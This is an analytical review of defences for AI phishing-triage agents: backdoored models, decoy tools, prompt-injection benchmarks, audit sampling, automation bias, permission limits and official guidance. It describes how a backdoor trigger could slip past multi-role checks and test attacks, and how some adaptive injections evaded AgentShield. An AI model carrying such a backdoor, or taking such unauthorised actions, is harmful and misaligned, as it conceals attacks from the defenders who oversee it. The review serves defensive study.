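Tsegai and colleagues used the same model for all three roles and did not test a poisoned one. A backdoor would probably eliminate the gain. If the trigger is a supplier's name, it will reach all three roles, because each receives the original alert. Hiding the investigator's reasoning stops the challenger from copying a bad argument, but it can't prevent a common-cause failure, in which a flaw in the shared weights affects every role.

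The backdoor might work in some roles and fail in others, because each role has its own instructions. But the judge makes the final decision, so a backdoor that worked only in the judge's role would be enough to close the alert.

A clean judge would not solve the whole problem either, because it relies on the evidence that the investigator collected. In the second scenario, AIDA missed one attack because the investigator searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, which the other two roles then agreed to close. A poisoned investigator could produce the same result by searching badly.

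Roles that share a model also share ordinary mistakes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three roles running on GPT-5.5 Chat debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji tried several versions of their instructions, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong with every version.

A firm would get more protection by running the judge on an unrelated model and letting the judge do its own searches. This model can be small. AIDA caught as many attacks on the 300-alert subset with Qwen3.5 9B, an open model, as with GPT-4.1. But it missed 91% of them with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5 9B, so the firm would have to test a model before using it.

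### Decoy tools

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so its use suggests an intrusion. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) places three fake tools, including one for exporting all user data, among an agent's real tools and plants five fake credentials. It also keeps a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts and email domains. It raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool, uses a fake credential or enters a value that isn't on the list.

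Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading data that may contain injected instructions. Most attacks failed because the models ignored the instructions. Of those that succeeded, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary tasks on GPT-4o-mini, so the true rate for such tasks is probably below 0.8%. They didn't measure false alarms on the other models.

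The count of 125 is puzzling because Rassul and Rashid report, in a comparison with another defence, that no attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded, even without protection. They may have used a looser definition of success in the main test.

AgentShield's list of approved values caught more attacks than its decoys did. The list raised 120 alarms on GPT-4o-mini and 127 on GPT-5-mini, while the fake tools raised 15 and 59. Much of AgentShield's success therefore comes from an ordinary check on what the agent is allowed to do.

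Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks to simulate attackers who knew about the defence. Some of these attackers knew only that it existed, others knew the names of the fake tools, and the best informed knew how all three layers worked. The researchers ran each attack in three languages, three times per model.

| Model | Successful attacks | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
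| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The seven undetected attacks got through two gaps that a developer could close. Llama sometimes added spaces to a bank account number, so an exact comparison missed it, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a field that AgentShield didn't check. But the attacks were fixed texts, and an attacker who could see the results and keep rewriting the text might find other gaps.

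Some attacks told the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but the agents still called fake tools 87 times. Agents that attackers run themselves can be much better at spotting decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions listed specific clues, and in 19% when they did not. An attacker who hijacks someone else's agent has less control over its instructions.

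A triggered decoy is strong evidence that an agent has been hijacked, but not proof. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a similar set of fake tools, treats any call to one as a confirmed attack because no harmless request leads to them. But Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, found that a legitimate agent used a planted fake key it came across, even though it already had the correct one, and the system cut off its access.

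Ghifiardi's main experiment also shows that decoys mainly detect attacks rather than prevent them. An attacking agent stole records in all 20 sessions when a web page leaked a real key, and in none after Ghifiardi closed the leak. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions.

AgentShield can't detect an agent that uses approved tools with approved values, as a triage agent does when it closes the clerk's report. The monitor in the SilentCall experiment has the same weakness. Somebody has to look at the alerts themselves to find the ones that were wrongly closed.

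### How many closed alerts to review

Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are hidden attacks. An analyst who reviews 100 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the attacks. For a 95% chance, the analyst would have to review about 1,390. If $N$ is the number of closed alerts, $k$ the number of hidden attacks and $n$ the number reviewed, the chance of seeing at least one is approximately

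$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

| Hidden attacks among 10,000 closed alerts | Chance of seeing one in 100 reviews | Reviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 18% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 64% | 295 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |

Random audits are therefore good at finding mass campaigns but poor at finding targeted attacks. In the earlier example, staff sent 1,000 reports about one campaign and a blind triage agent closed them all. If those were among 10,000 closed alerts, an analyst would need to review only 29 at random for a 95% chance of finding the campaign. Audits must be frequent, though, because a monthly review could find the campaign weeks after the victims had lost their money.

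An analyst can improve the chance of catching a hidden attack by concentrating on the riskiest alerts. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 alerts involve payments or passwords, and these include 15 of the 20 hidden attacks. Reviewing 100 alerts chosen at random from this group gives a 54% chance of seeing at least one attack, three times the chance from a random sample of 100 from all the alerts. Reviewing about 360 from the group would raise the chance to 95%.

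Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest that closing an alert after searches that found no records is another sign of risk. The five older approaches were wrong in 211 of 1,148 such closures, or 18%. The paper's totals imply an error rate of about 9% for their other closures. Both rates would be much lower in a SOC with fewer real attacks, but an analyst might still find more mistakes by starting with the closures that followed empty searches.

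This sign reveals careless investigations, but a poisoned agent might search thoroughly and still close the alert. The firm should therefore also select alerts for review by what an attacker could gain from them, and choose part of the sample at random in case the attacker knows which alerts the firm prefers.

### Planting test attacks

A seeded test attack is a harmless imitation attack that defenders plant to see whether their system detects it. It is more efficient than an audit because the defenders already know the right answer. If a working triage agent detects 60% of phishing reports, it has only a 1% chance of missing five varied test attacks in a row, so five misses would be good evidence of a general failure.

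A backdoor with an unknown trigger is much harder to find this way. Suppose the trigger is the name of one of the firm's 1,000 suppliers, and the defenders send 100 test attacks that each name a supplier at random. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 10%. Even if one did, it would add only one miss to the 40 or so expected from a working agent.

The defenders would need 5,000 test attacks to test each supplier five times. A working agent would miss all five attacks for about ten harmless names by chance, so the defenders would have to retest those names along with the real trigger. They would not find the trigger if it were a phrase or a combination they hadn't thought of.

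Live tests have one advantage over tests before deployment, because they carry the current date. If a backdoor made an agent dismiss all phishing from 1 March onwards, daily test attacks would expose it that day.

The agent must not be able to tell the tests from real attacks. If every test email carried the same hidden label, an attacker who learned of it could train a backdoor that switched off whenever the label was present. The defenders should keep their list of tests somewhere the agent can't read.

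### What human reviewers miss

The arithmetic so far assumes that the analyst recognises every attack. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested this assumption with 167 professional analysts, who each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, while a control group did not.

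The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono planted a false verdict on one phishing email in each analyst's queue. The verdict labelled the email "not malicious" and came with an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, while the control group missed 17% of such emails. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. A poisoned agent that gave plausible explanations could exploit it in the same way.

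The analysts did not blindly trust every verdict. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, they agreed about as often as the control group made the same mistake unaided. They had been told that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so some trust in those verdicts was reasonable.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that human review adds little for reported emails the agent classifies as harmless, because reviewers tend to agree with it. Closing those reports without human review, as the product does, saves a lot of time when the agent is sound. With its help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, or about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that are phishing. But if the agent may be compromised, reviewers' tendency to agree with it is a reason to have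 people review a sample of reports without seeing its verdicts.

In the audit example, an analyst who recognises 83% of attacks, like the control group, would need about 1,680 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 attacks. An analyst who sees the agent's verdicts and recognises only 54% would need about 2,580. At roughly two minutes per email, based on Bono's timings, hiding the verdicts would save about 30 hours.

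Hiding the agent's verdicts from analysts also leads to more false alarms. The control group wrongly called 35% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for the analysts who saw the agent's correct verdicts. At the 35% rate, an audit of 1,680 closed alerts would produce almost 600 false alarms, so a second person would have to check the emails that the first one flagged.

### Limiting what the agent can do

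Telling an agent to be careful is a weak safeguard. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed three models to get approval before any dangerous operation, and they still allowed 78% of the dangerous operations in the test. A separate program can enforce such a rule whatever the model decides. Jing combined such a program with a sandbox, which restricts the files and systems that a program can reach. The combination cut the share of successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The sandbox contributed much of the improvement, since 30.8% of attacks succeeded without it.

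*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a more detailed system of permissions. Each time the model proposes an action, a separate program checks whether the agent may do this for the stated purpose, whether it has completed the required earlier steps, and where the important details came from. For example, the program would refuse a payment to an account that appears only in an untrusted email. If the action passes, the agent receives a permit that soon expires.

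On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Suresh and Gao did not test attackers who adapted to the system. The system also can't stop attacks that only change what the agent writes, which is how some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

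A triage agent needs permission to close alerts, but the firm can restrict which ones. A program could block the agent from closing reports about changed bank details, reports from people who clicked the link, and reports about messages that several people found suspicious. A backdoor can't override these rules, although analysts would have more alerts to review.

The firm can also limit how much email an agent sends. If a hijacked agent could write to only 20 people an hour, it would need about three weeks to send 10,000 phishing messages. In the earlier example, each delivered message had a 6% chance of causing an alert when triage worked independently. At that rate, the chance of an alert would be 71% within the first hour and 98% within three.

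However, a limit on the number of actions applies equally to good and bad ones. In one of Suresh and Gao's scenarios, an agent restricted only by time and number of calls made eight calls before reaching its limit, while the full system blocked every malicious call. A single fraudulent email to the accounts clerk would also stay well within the hourly limit.

### Detecting and stopping phishing without the model

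Simple programs can check the agent's work, and they have no weights to poison and don't follow instructions in emails. One could compare the bank account on each invoice with the account on file for that supplier. Another could count phishing reports from staff. If a firm normally receives 50 reports a day and suddenly receives 1,000, the increase reveals a campaign even if the agent closes every report and no two emails are alike. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the campaign out, but at ten extra reports a day, the same campaign would take more than three months.

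Staff also need a way to reach a person without going through the agent, such as a phone number for the SOC. An employee who still thinks an email is suspicious after the agent has closed the report can then ask for a second opinion.

Other safeguards, such as passkeys, protect people who have already believed the message. A passkey replaces a password with a private key on the user's device. As Microsoft explains, it works only on the website or app the user created it for, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful.

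The available figures don't show how much phishing this prevents. Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft* reports that modern multi-factor sign-in, which requires proof of identity besides a password, blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. But nearly all the attacks Microsoft counts target passwords, and many may be automated guesses rather than phishing. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 99.97% coverage for phishing-resistant sign-in at the company. This shows that a large organisation can adopt it, but not how many attacks it stops.

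Attackers can also steal the token that keeps a user signed in. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), attackers get around multi-factor sign-in ten times as often by stealing tokens with malware as by using fake login pages. A passkey doesn't protect a token on an infected computer.

Secure sign-in doesn't help the clerk who pays a fraudulent invoice either, because the clerk is a genuine user making a payment on purpose. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank found in their *Joint report on payment fraud* (2025) that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because scams had tricked them into paying. Strong authentication was clearly associated with less card fraud, but the EBA said its effect on transfers was less clear.

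Banks can check the recipient instead. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, payment providers throughout Europe have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number since 9 October 2025 and tell the payer the result before the payment goes out. If the clerk enters the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number, the mismatch should produce a warning. The clerk could still ignore it or believe a false explanation for the different name. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* reports that some companies that pay many invoices in one batch fear the check will cause delays, although a company that sells the service says this fear is misplaced.

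The clerk can also telephone the supplier, which doesn't depend on any model, though none of these figures measures how much fraud such calls prevent. The clerk has to place the call, because an incoming call or text is no safer than an email. In phishing simulations, lures by voice or text had a median click rate 40% higher than that of the comparison group (Verizon, 2026).

### What to do when the agent looks compromised

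When a firm suspects that an agent is compromised, it should first take away the agent's power to close alerts, send messages and change accounts. People or an unrelated model must take over the agent's alert queue. Otherwise an attacker could disable the firm's triage by making a healthy agent look compromised.

Software can isolate an agent quickly. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacker logged in to a decoy server, and within about 0.3 seconds the system was refusing that attacker's requests. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. But the automatic blocks, which lasted 15 minutes, also cut off the legitimate agent that used the fake credential. That is a good reason to make such blocks narrow and easy to reverse.

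Before changing anything else, the firm should save the exact model, its instructions, its stored lessons and its logs for investigators. It can then return to an earlier version if that version is clean, but a backdoor may have been present since the firm first installed the model. If the firm can't tell whether an earlier version is clean, switching to an unrelated model is safer. The firm also has to remove any lessons the agent may have learned from an attacker.

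The firm must also revoke the agent's credentials and those of any connected tools, in case someone has stolen them. Short-lived permissions make this easier. In Suresh and Gao's sample policy for a bank, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

The firm then has to re-examine every alert the agent has closed since the firm installed the model. An unrelated model can do the first pass. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, so checking 10,000 alerts would cost about $1,100. If those alerts included 20 hidden attacks and the unrelated model recognised 60% of them, it would find 12. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag about 500 harmless alerts, which would take analysts around 17 hours to check at two minutes each. The analysts should start with recent alerts about payments and passwords, where they may still be able to prevent a loss.

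A firm can re-examine its agent's past verdicts only if it has kept the original messages and a complete record of those verdicts. Jing found that a log silently lost 9.7% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.3% when eight did. A firm that relied on such a log could re-examine every alert in it and still miss some of the attacks its agent had dismissed.

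## Official guidance, surveys of practice and the dispute over deployment

Government agencies have published a lot of advice on AI agents since late 2025. The advice is based on expert judgement, and the agencies rarely cite tests showing that a recommendation works. They give much more detail on limiting an agent than on detecting whether somebody has poisoned its model.

### What the agencies recommend

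One of the two joint publications that matter most to a SOC is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre [ASD's ACSC], 2026), which covers agents of all kinds. Agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published it in May 2026. In its announcement of the guidance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) noted that agents increasingly work in mission-critical environments. The agencies nevertheless advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

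The second, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), covers defensive uses and is more encouraging. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ (2026), released it on 12 August and lists Australian, Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies as authors, but no US agency.

David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, makes the clearest official argument about prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database to treat form input as data. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises against using a language model where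 the remaining risk is unacceptable.

| Topic | *Careful adoption* | *Opportunities* | David C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model origin | Use components from a trusted list | Keep an inventory of AI components and ask vendors for the model's history | Not discussed |
| Permissions | The minimum needed, checked at each request | The minimum needed, with autonomous actions narrow, preapproved and reversible | No more than the author of the text has |
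| Logging | Record tool use and decisions where the agent can't alter them | Make actions traceable and protect logs from tampering | Record the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions, under rules the agent doesn't set | Before high-impact or state-changing actions | Not discussed |
| Incident response | Rehearse the compromise of an agent and be able to restore an earlier version | Test how defence continues without the AI, and restore an earlier model if poisoning is suspected | Investigate failed tool calls as possible early signs of attack |

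The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace it. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises the interim advice's three levels of autonomy: the agent suggests and a person acts, the agent acts with a person approving each step, or the agent acts alone. Agents that act more freely need stronger controls. Microsoft's triage agent acts alone when it closes an alert, so it belongs at the third level even though it can't send email. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to shut an agent down quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

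NIST's recent work is mostly groundwork for later standards. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported a plan to adapt the US government's existing security controls to AI, including agents. NIST has since started a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It is also revising its taxonomy of attacks on AI, and comments on the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), are due by 18 December. The taxonomy covers data poisoning, but its main purpose is to provide a common vocabulary for future guidance.

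### An incident that depends on its cause

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to firms that use them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A footnote explains that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so neither is the primary cause of a control incident.

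A poisoned triage agent that closed phishing reports would therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This classification makes sense because an attacker is responsible and the firm may need to look for an intruder. But it is harder to apply on the first day of an investigation, when the firm may not know what caused the wrong verdicts.

A firm with separate plans for the two kinds of incident might lose hours deciding which to use. The first steps, described earlier, are the same in both cases, so the firm can classify the incident after taking them.

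### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

The best-supported advice is to enforce limits outside the model. Such limits stopped most attacks in experiments by Jing and by Suresh and Gao. Those experiments mostly tested injection and dangerous commands, but an external limit still applies if the model is poisoned.

The evidence for written instructions is weaker. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling agents exactly what they may do, and ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest explicitly listing forbidden actions. But Jing's models allowed most of the dangerous operations despite an instruction to get approval, and Llama remained vulnerable even with Shah's instruction to fix nothing. Instructions take little effort to write, so they are worth giving, but a firm shouldn't count them as a barrier. Heaton reports that the NCSC similarly tells organisations not to rely on safety features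 built into the model.

Official advice on filters for injected text is inconsistent. *Careful adoption* recommends them as a partial measure. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways, and is wary of products whose sellers promise to "stop" prompt injection. Most of the experiments support David C's view, because the most effective texts were often cover stories with no suspicious phrase to block.

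Human approval is less reliable than its place in the guidance suggests. Bono's trial showed that analysts often accept an agent's false all-clear. *Opportunities* addresses this problem by telling buyers to ask vendors about automation bias and to look for designs that encourage analysts to challenge the AI.

*Careful adoption* also recommends redundant agents that check each other's work, but does not specify that they should run on different models. A firm could therefore follow the advice by running three copies of one poisoned model. The guidance also calls for several independent monitoring systems, which would help more if their independence extended to the underlying model.

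### Advice that addresses a poisoned model

Only a few of the recommendations are specific to poisoning. The main one is to record where a model came from. *Opportunities* recommends that organisations maintain an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data sources and outside services in a product. It also suggests asking vendors how they protect training data and whether they reuse customers' data for training. Reuse matters for triage because an attacker who influences customers' verdicts could poison a product that learns from them.

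No experiment described so far shows that such a list prevents poisoning. A dishonest publisher could falsify the list, as with the records of origin discussed earlier. But the list could show a buyer in advance that the filter and the triage agent use the same model.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Like a signature, this would expose a swapped model but not one poisoned from the start.

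*Opportunities* recommends testing AI tools in the firm's own environment, since vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. Such tests will find ordinary weaknesses but probably not a backdoor. A more promising recommendation for dealing with backdoors is to test how defence continues when the AI tools fail or are compromised. Without knowing the trigger, a firm could run a realistic exercise in which a substitute agent closes every report, then measure how long it takes anyone to notice. This tests the firm's other defences, so a good result is not evidence that the real model has no backdoor.

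### What surveys can and can't show

Surveys could show how many firms follow official guidance, but good public figures are hard to find on how many SOCs use agents, what those agents may do without approval, and how many firms monitor them.

Most of the available figures are about attacks. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 32% of organisations reported a prompt injection attack. Nearly 62% reported either a deepfake social engineering attack or an attempt to fool a biometric login with AI-generated video or audio. Darktrace sells AI-based security products, so it benefits when buyers worry about such attacks.

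The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sponsorship. The 62% covers deception of both people and machines, so it can't be read as the share of firms that faced deepfake fraud. The meaning of the 32% depends on whether respondents counted failed attempts. A firm could truthfully report an attack because its filter blocked one clumsy injection, while another may report none because it never noticed that its triage agent had accepted a plausible cover story. The figure could therefore overstate harm and undercount attempts.

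A survey about poisoned models would undercount even more, because respondents can report only the backdoors they have found.

Even the question "Do you use AI in your SOC?" is a poor one, because a manager whose software writes summaries and one whose agent closes thousands of alerts alone could both answer yes. ASD's ACSC describes uses ranging from features inside existing security products to general language models and the most capable new ones. Vendors' figures don't show how customers use these products either. Microsoft's announcement that its agent could triage about 80% of a typical queue describes the product's capability, not how many customers use it that way.

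A more useful survey would ask whether an agent can close phishing reports without approval, how many closed reports a person reviews each week, and whether that person sees the agent's verdict first. It would also ask whether the mail filter and the triage agent run on the same model. Many security managers may not know, which would also be a useful finding.

### The case against agents in cyber defence

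The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence at all. Like David C, it starts from the premise that language models can't reliably separate data from instructions. Defensive work consists largely of reading material that attackers wrote, so this weakness affects its central task. AI Now thinks limiting an agent's autonomy can reduce the exposure but will not remove the problem, which comes from the model's design.

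It then rejects the usual fallback of having a person approve each step. People who approve many requests under time pressure tend to trust the machine or stop reading carefully. Bono's results give this some support.

AI Now's recommendation goes beyond what its experiment tested. The researchers attacked coding agents that could run commands, which a triage agent with narrow permissions can't do. But AI Now also opposes agents that read untrusted data whenever their output informs security decisions. That would rule out even a model that only labels emails, if someone acts on the labels. This extension is reasonable for hidden phishing, because the attacker only needs the model to mislabel the email.

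The argument shows that attackers can probably mislead an agent, but a firm also needs to know how often they will succeed. In the experiments described earlier, success rates ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the attack. AI Now can reply that determined attackers will do better than researchers with a limited number of attempts, and that a defender has to withstand every attack.

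A comparison with human analysts is also missing. Analysts without an agent miss attacks too, and social engineering exists because people are easy to mislead. Anyone who recommends removing the agent needs to explain who will read the reports instead.

### The case for moving quickly

AI Now says that the US is accelerating its use of defensive AI across intelligence and defence, and that checking untrusted code is a heavily advertised use. Some of the most developed public arguments for rapid deployment come from Britain. The NCSC has proposed Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agency says that attackers can already use AI to cut weeks of reconnaissance and vulnerability searches to minutes.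 Defenders working at human speed would have less and less time to respond.

The NCSC similarly predicted in an earlier forecast that attackers' use of AI would make threats harder to track unless defenders had effective AI of their own. It also judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. That judgement may have been too cautious, given the AI-run theft of credentials that Google disclosed in September 2026.

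The strongest argument for using agents against phishing is the volume of reports. If staff send 1,000 reports about one campaign and each takes an analyst 30 minutes, the upper figure Microsoft gives, the work takes 500 hours. Ten analysts working eight-hour days would need more than six days, by which time most victims would have lost their passwords or money. A real SOC would group similar reports, but grouping is harder when AI has written every email differently. Bono's trial also showed that a sound triage agent helps analysts find phishing much faster. On this view, refusing to use agents is also risky, because analysts will not read some reports in time.

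However, much of the case for speed concerns tasks other than triage. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes Cyber Shield's agents as first identifying vulnerabilities and threats and later making automated repairs. The UK AI Security Institute and the NCSC argue more broadly, in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, that AI could help to strengthen systems and improve threat detection. An agent that fails to find a flaw in a program leaves the firm about where it was, whereas a triage agent that wrongly closes a report removes a warning the firm already had. Success at finding flaws is therefore weak evidence that a firm should hand triage to an agent.

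Defenders will not necessarily gain as much from AI as attackers do. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, states that "Defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can" and cites the maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems political. A defender's agent that disables the wrong hundred accounts stops people working, and someone has to answer for the disruption, whereas an attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence.

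Urgency can also justify remedies other than AI agents. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, but blamed longstanding weaknesses caused by "tech on the cheap" and called for investment in resilience. Passkeys, software updates and calls to suppliers would contribute to that resilience without requiring an agent.

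### Agents that the firm expects to fail

The third position accepts AI Now's premise that nobody can guarantee a model will resist manipulation, but not its conclusion. On this view, the firm should assume that the model will sometimes fail and prepare to survive the failure. ASD's ACSC and its partners take roughly this view, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian agency wants autonomy in cyber defence to increase only as confidence and assurance improve.

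David C cites a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* explains the Rule of Two, under which an agent may hold no more than two high-risk capabilities in a session. Two of these capabilities are reading untrusted input and having access to sensitive systems or private data. In the usual version of the rule, the third is changing things or communicating with the outside world.

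These rules work well for many office agents, such as an assistant that summarises incoming mail and has no need to send money, but they fit triage badly. An outsider who emails the accounts clerk has no right to close alerts, so under the first rule the agent would lose that right whenever it read the outsider's message. The second rule would also stop the agent from closing the alert, because it already reads untrusted email and searches the firm's security data. An agent that strictly followed either rule could recommend closing an alert but not close it, so analysts would still have to do much of the work they bought the product to avoid.

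The joint guidance also leaves open whether an AI system may close an alert without human approval. Closing an alert seems to meet the test in *Opportunities* for an autonomous action, because it is narrow, a firm can approve it in advance, and an analyst can reopen the alert. But it also changes the state of the system, and the same guidance calls for human approval of such changes. Although the closure is reversible, the payment that the clerk makes an hour later may not be. In one of the guidance's examples, a SOC gradually builds confidence in an AI platform's ability to suppress false positives, but it would build the same confidence in a backdoored model.

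A workable compromise is to restrict which reports the agent may close. If it could close only reports about newsletters and obvious spam, an attacker would have to disguise a phishing message as one of those, which would be hard to do with a request to change a supplier's bank details.

### The facts on which they disagree

Much of the dispute is about a few quantities. Let $h$ be the share of attacks that a SOC misses, or catches too late, without an agent, and let $a$ be the share with a sound agent. Suppose a compromised agent misses everything, and attackers exploit this by sending $k$ times the usual number of attacks. If $c$ is the chance that the agent is compromised, using it lets fewer attacks through on average only when

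$$c<\frac{h-a}{k-a}$$

This example uses the earlier 40% miss rate for $a$ and assumes that the SOC would miss 60% without the agent. If attackers don't increase their efforts, the agent is worth using as long as the chance of compromise is below 33%. If they send ten times as many attacks, the limit falls to about 2%. Audits and counts of staff reports can end a large campaign early, and if these checks kept the increase to a factor of two, the limit would rise to 12.5%.

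People who favour rapid deployment think $h$ is high and rising, because human analysts can't keep up. AI Now thinks $c$ is high for any agent that reads what attackers write. Those who want narrow permissions try to keep $k$ small so that they don't have to settle how high $h$ and $c$ are.

Each firm can measure part of this itself. Bono's control group missed 17% of the planted phishing emails, though each participant had only 25 emails to judge. If a firm's analysts did that well on every report and had no backlog, the firm would do worse with the agent in this example, even if nobody ever compromised the agent. The comparison would be very different for a firm with a week's backlog.

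The chance of compromise is the hardest to estimate. A firm can hire testers to attack its agent with injected text and count how often they succeed, but it has no comparable way to estimate the chance of a backdoor.
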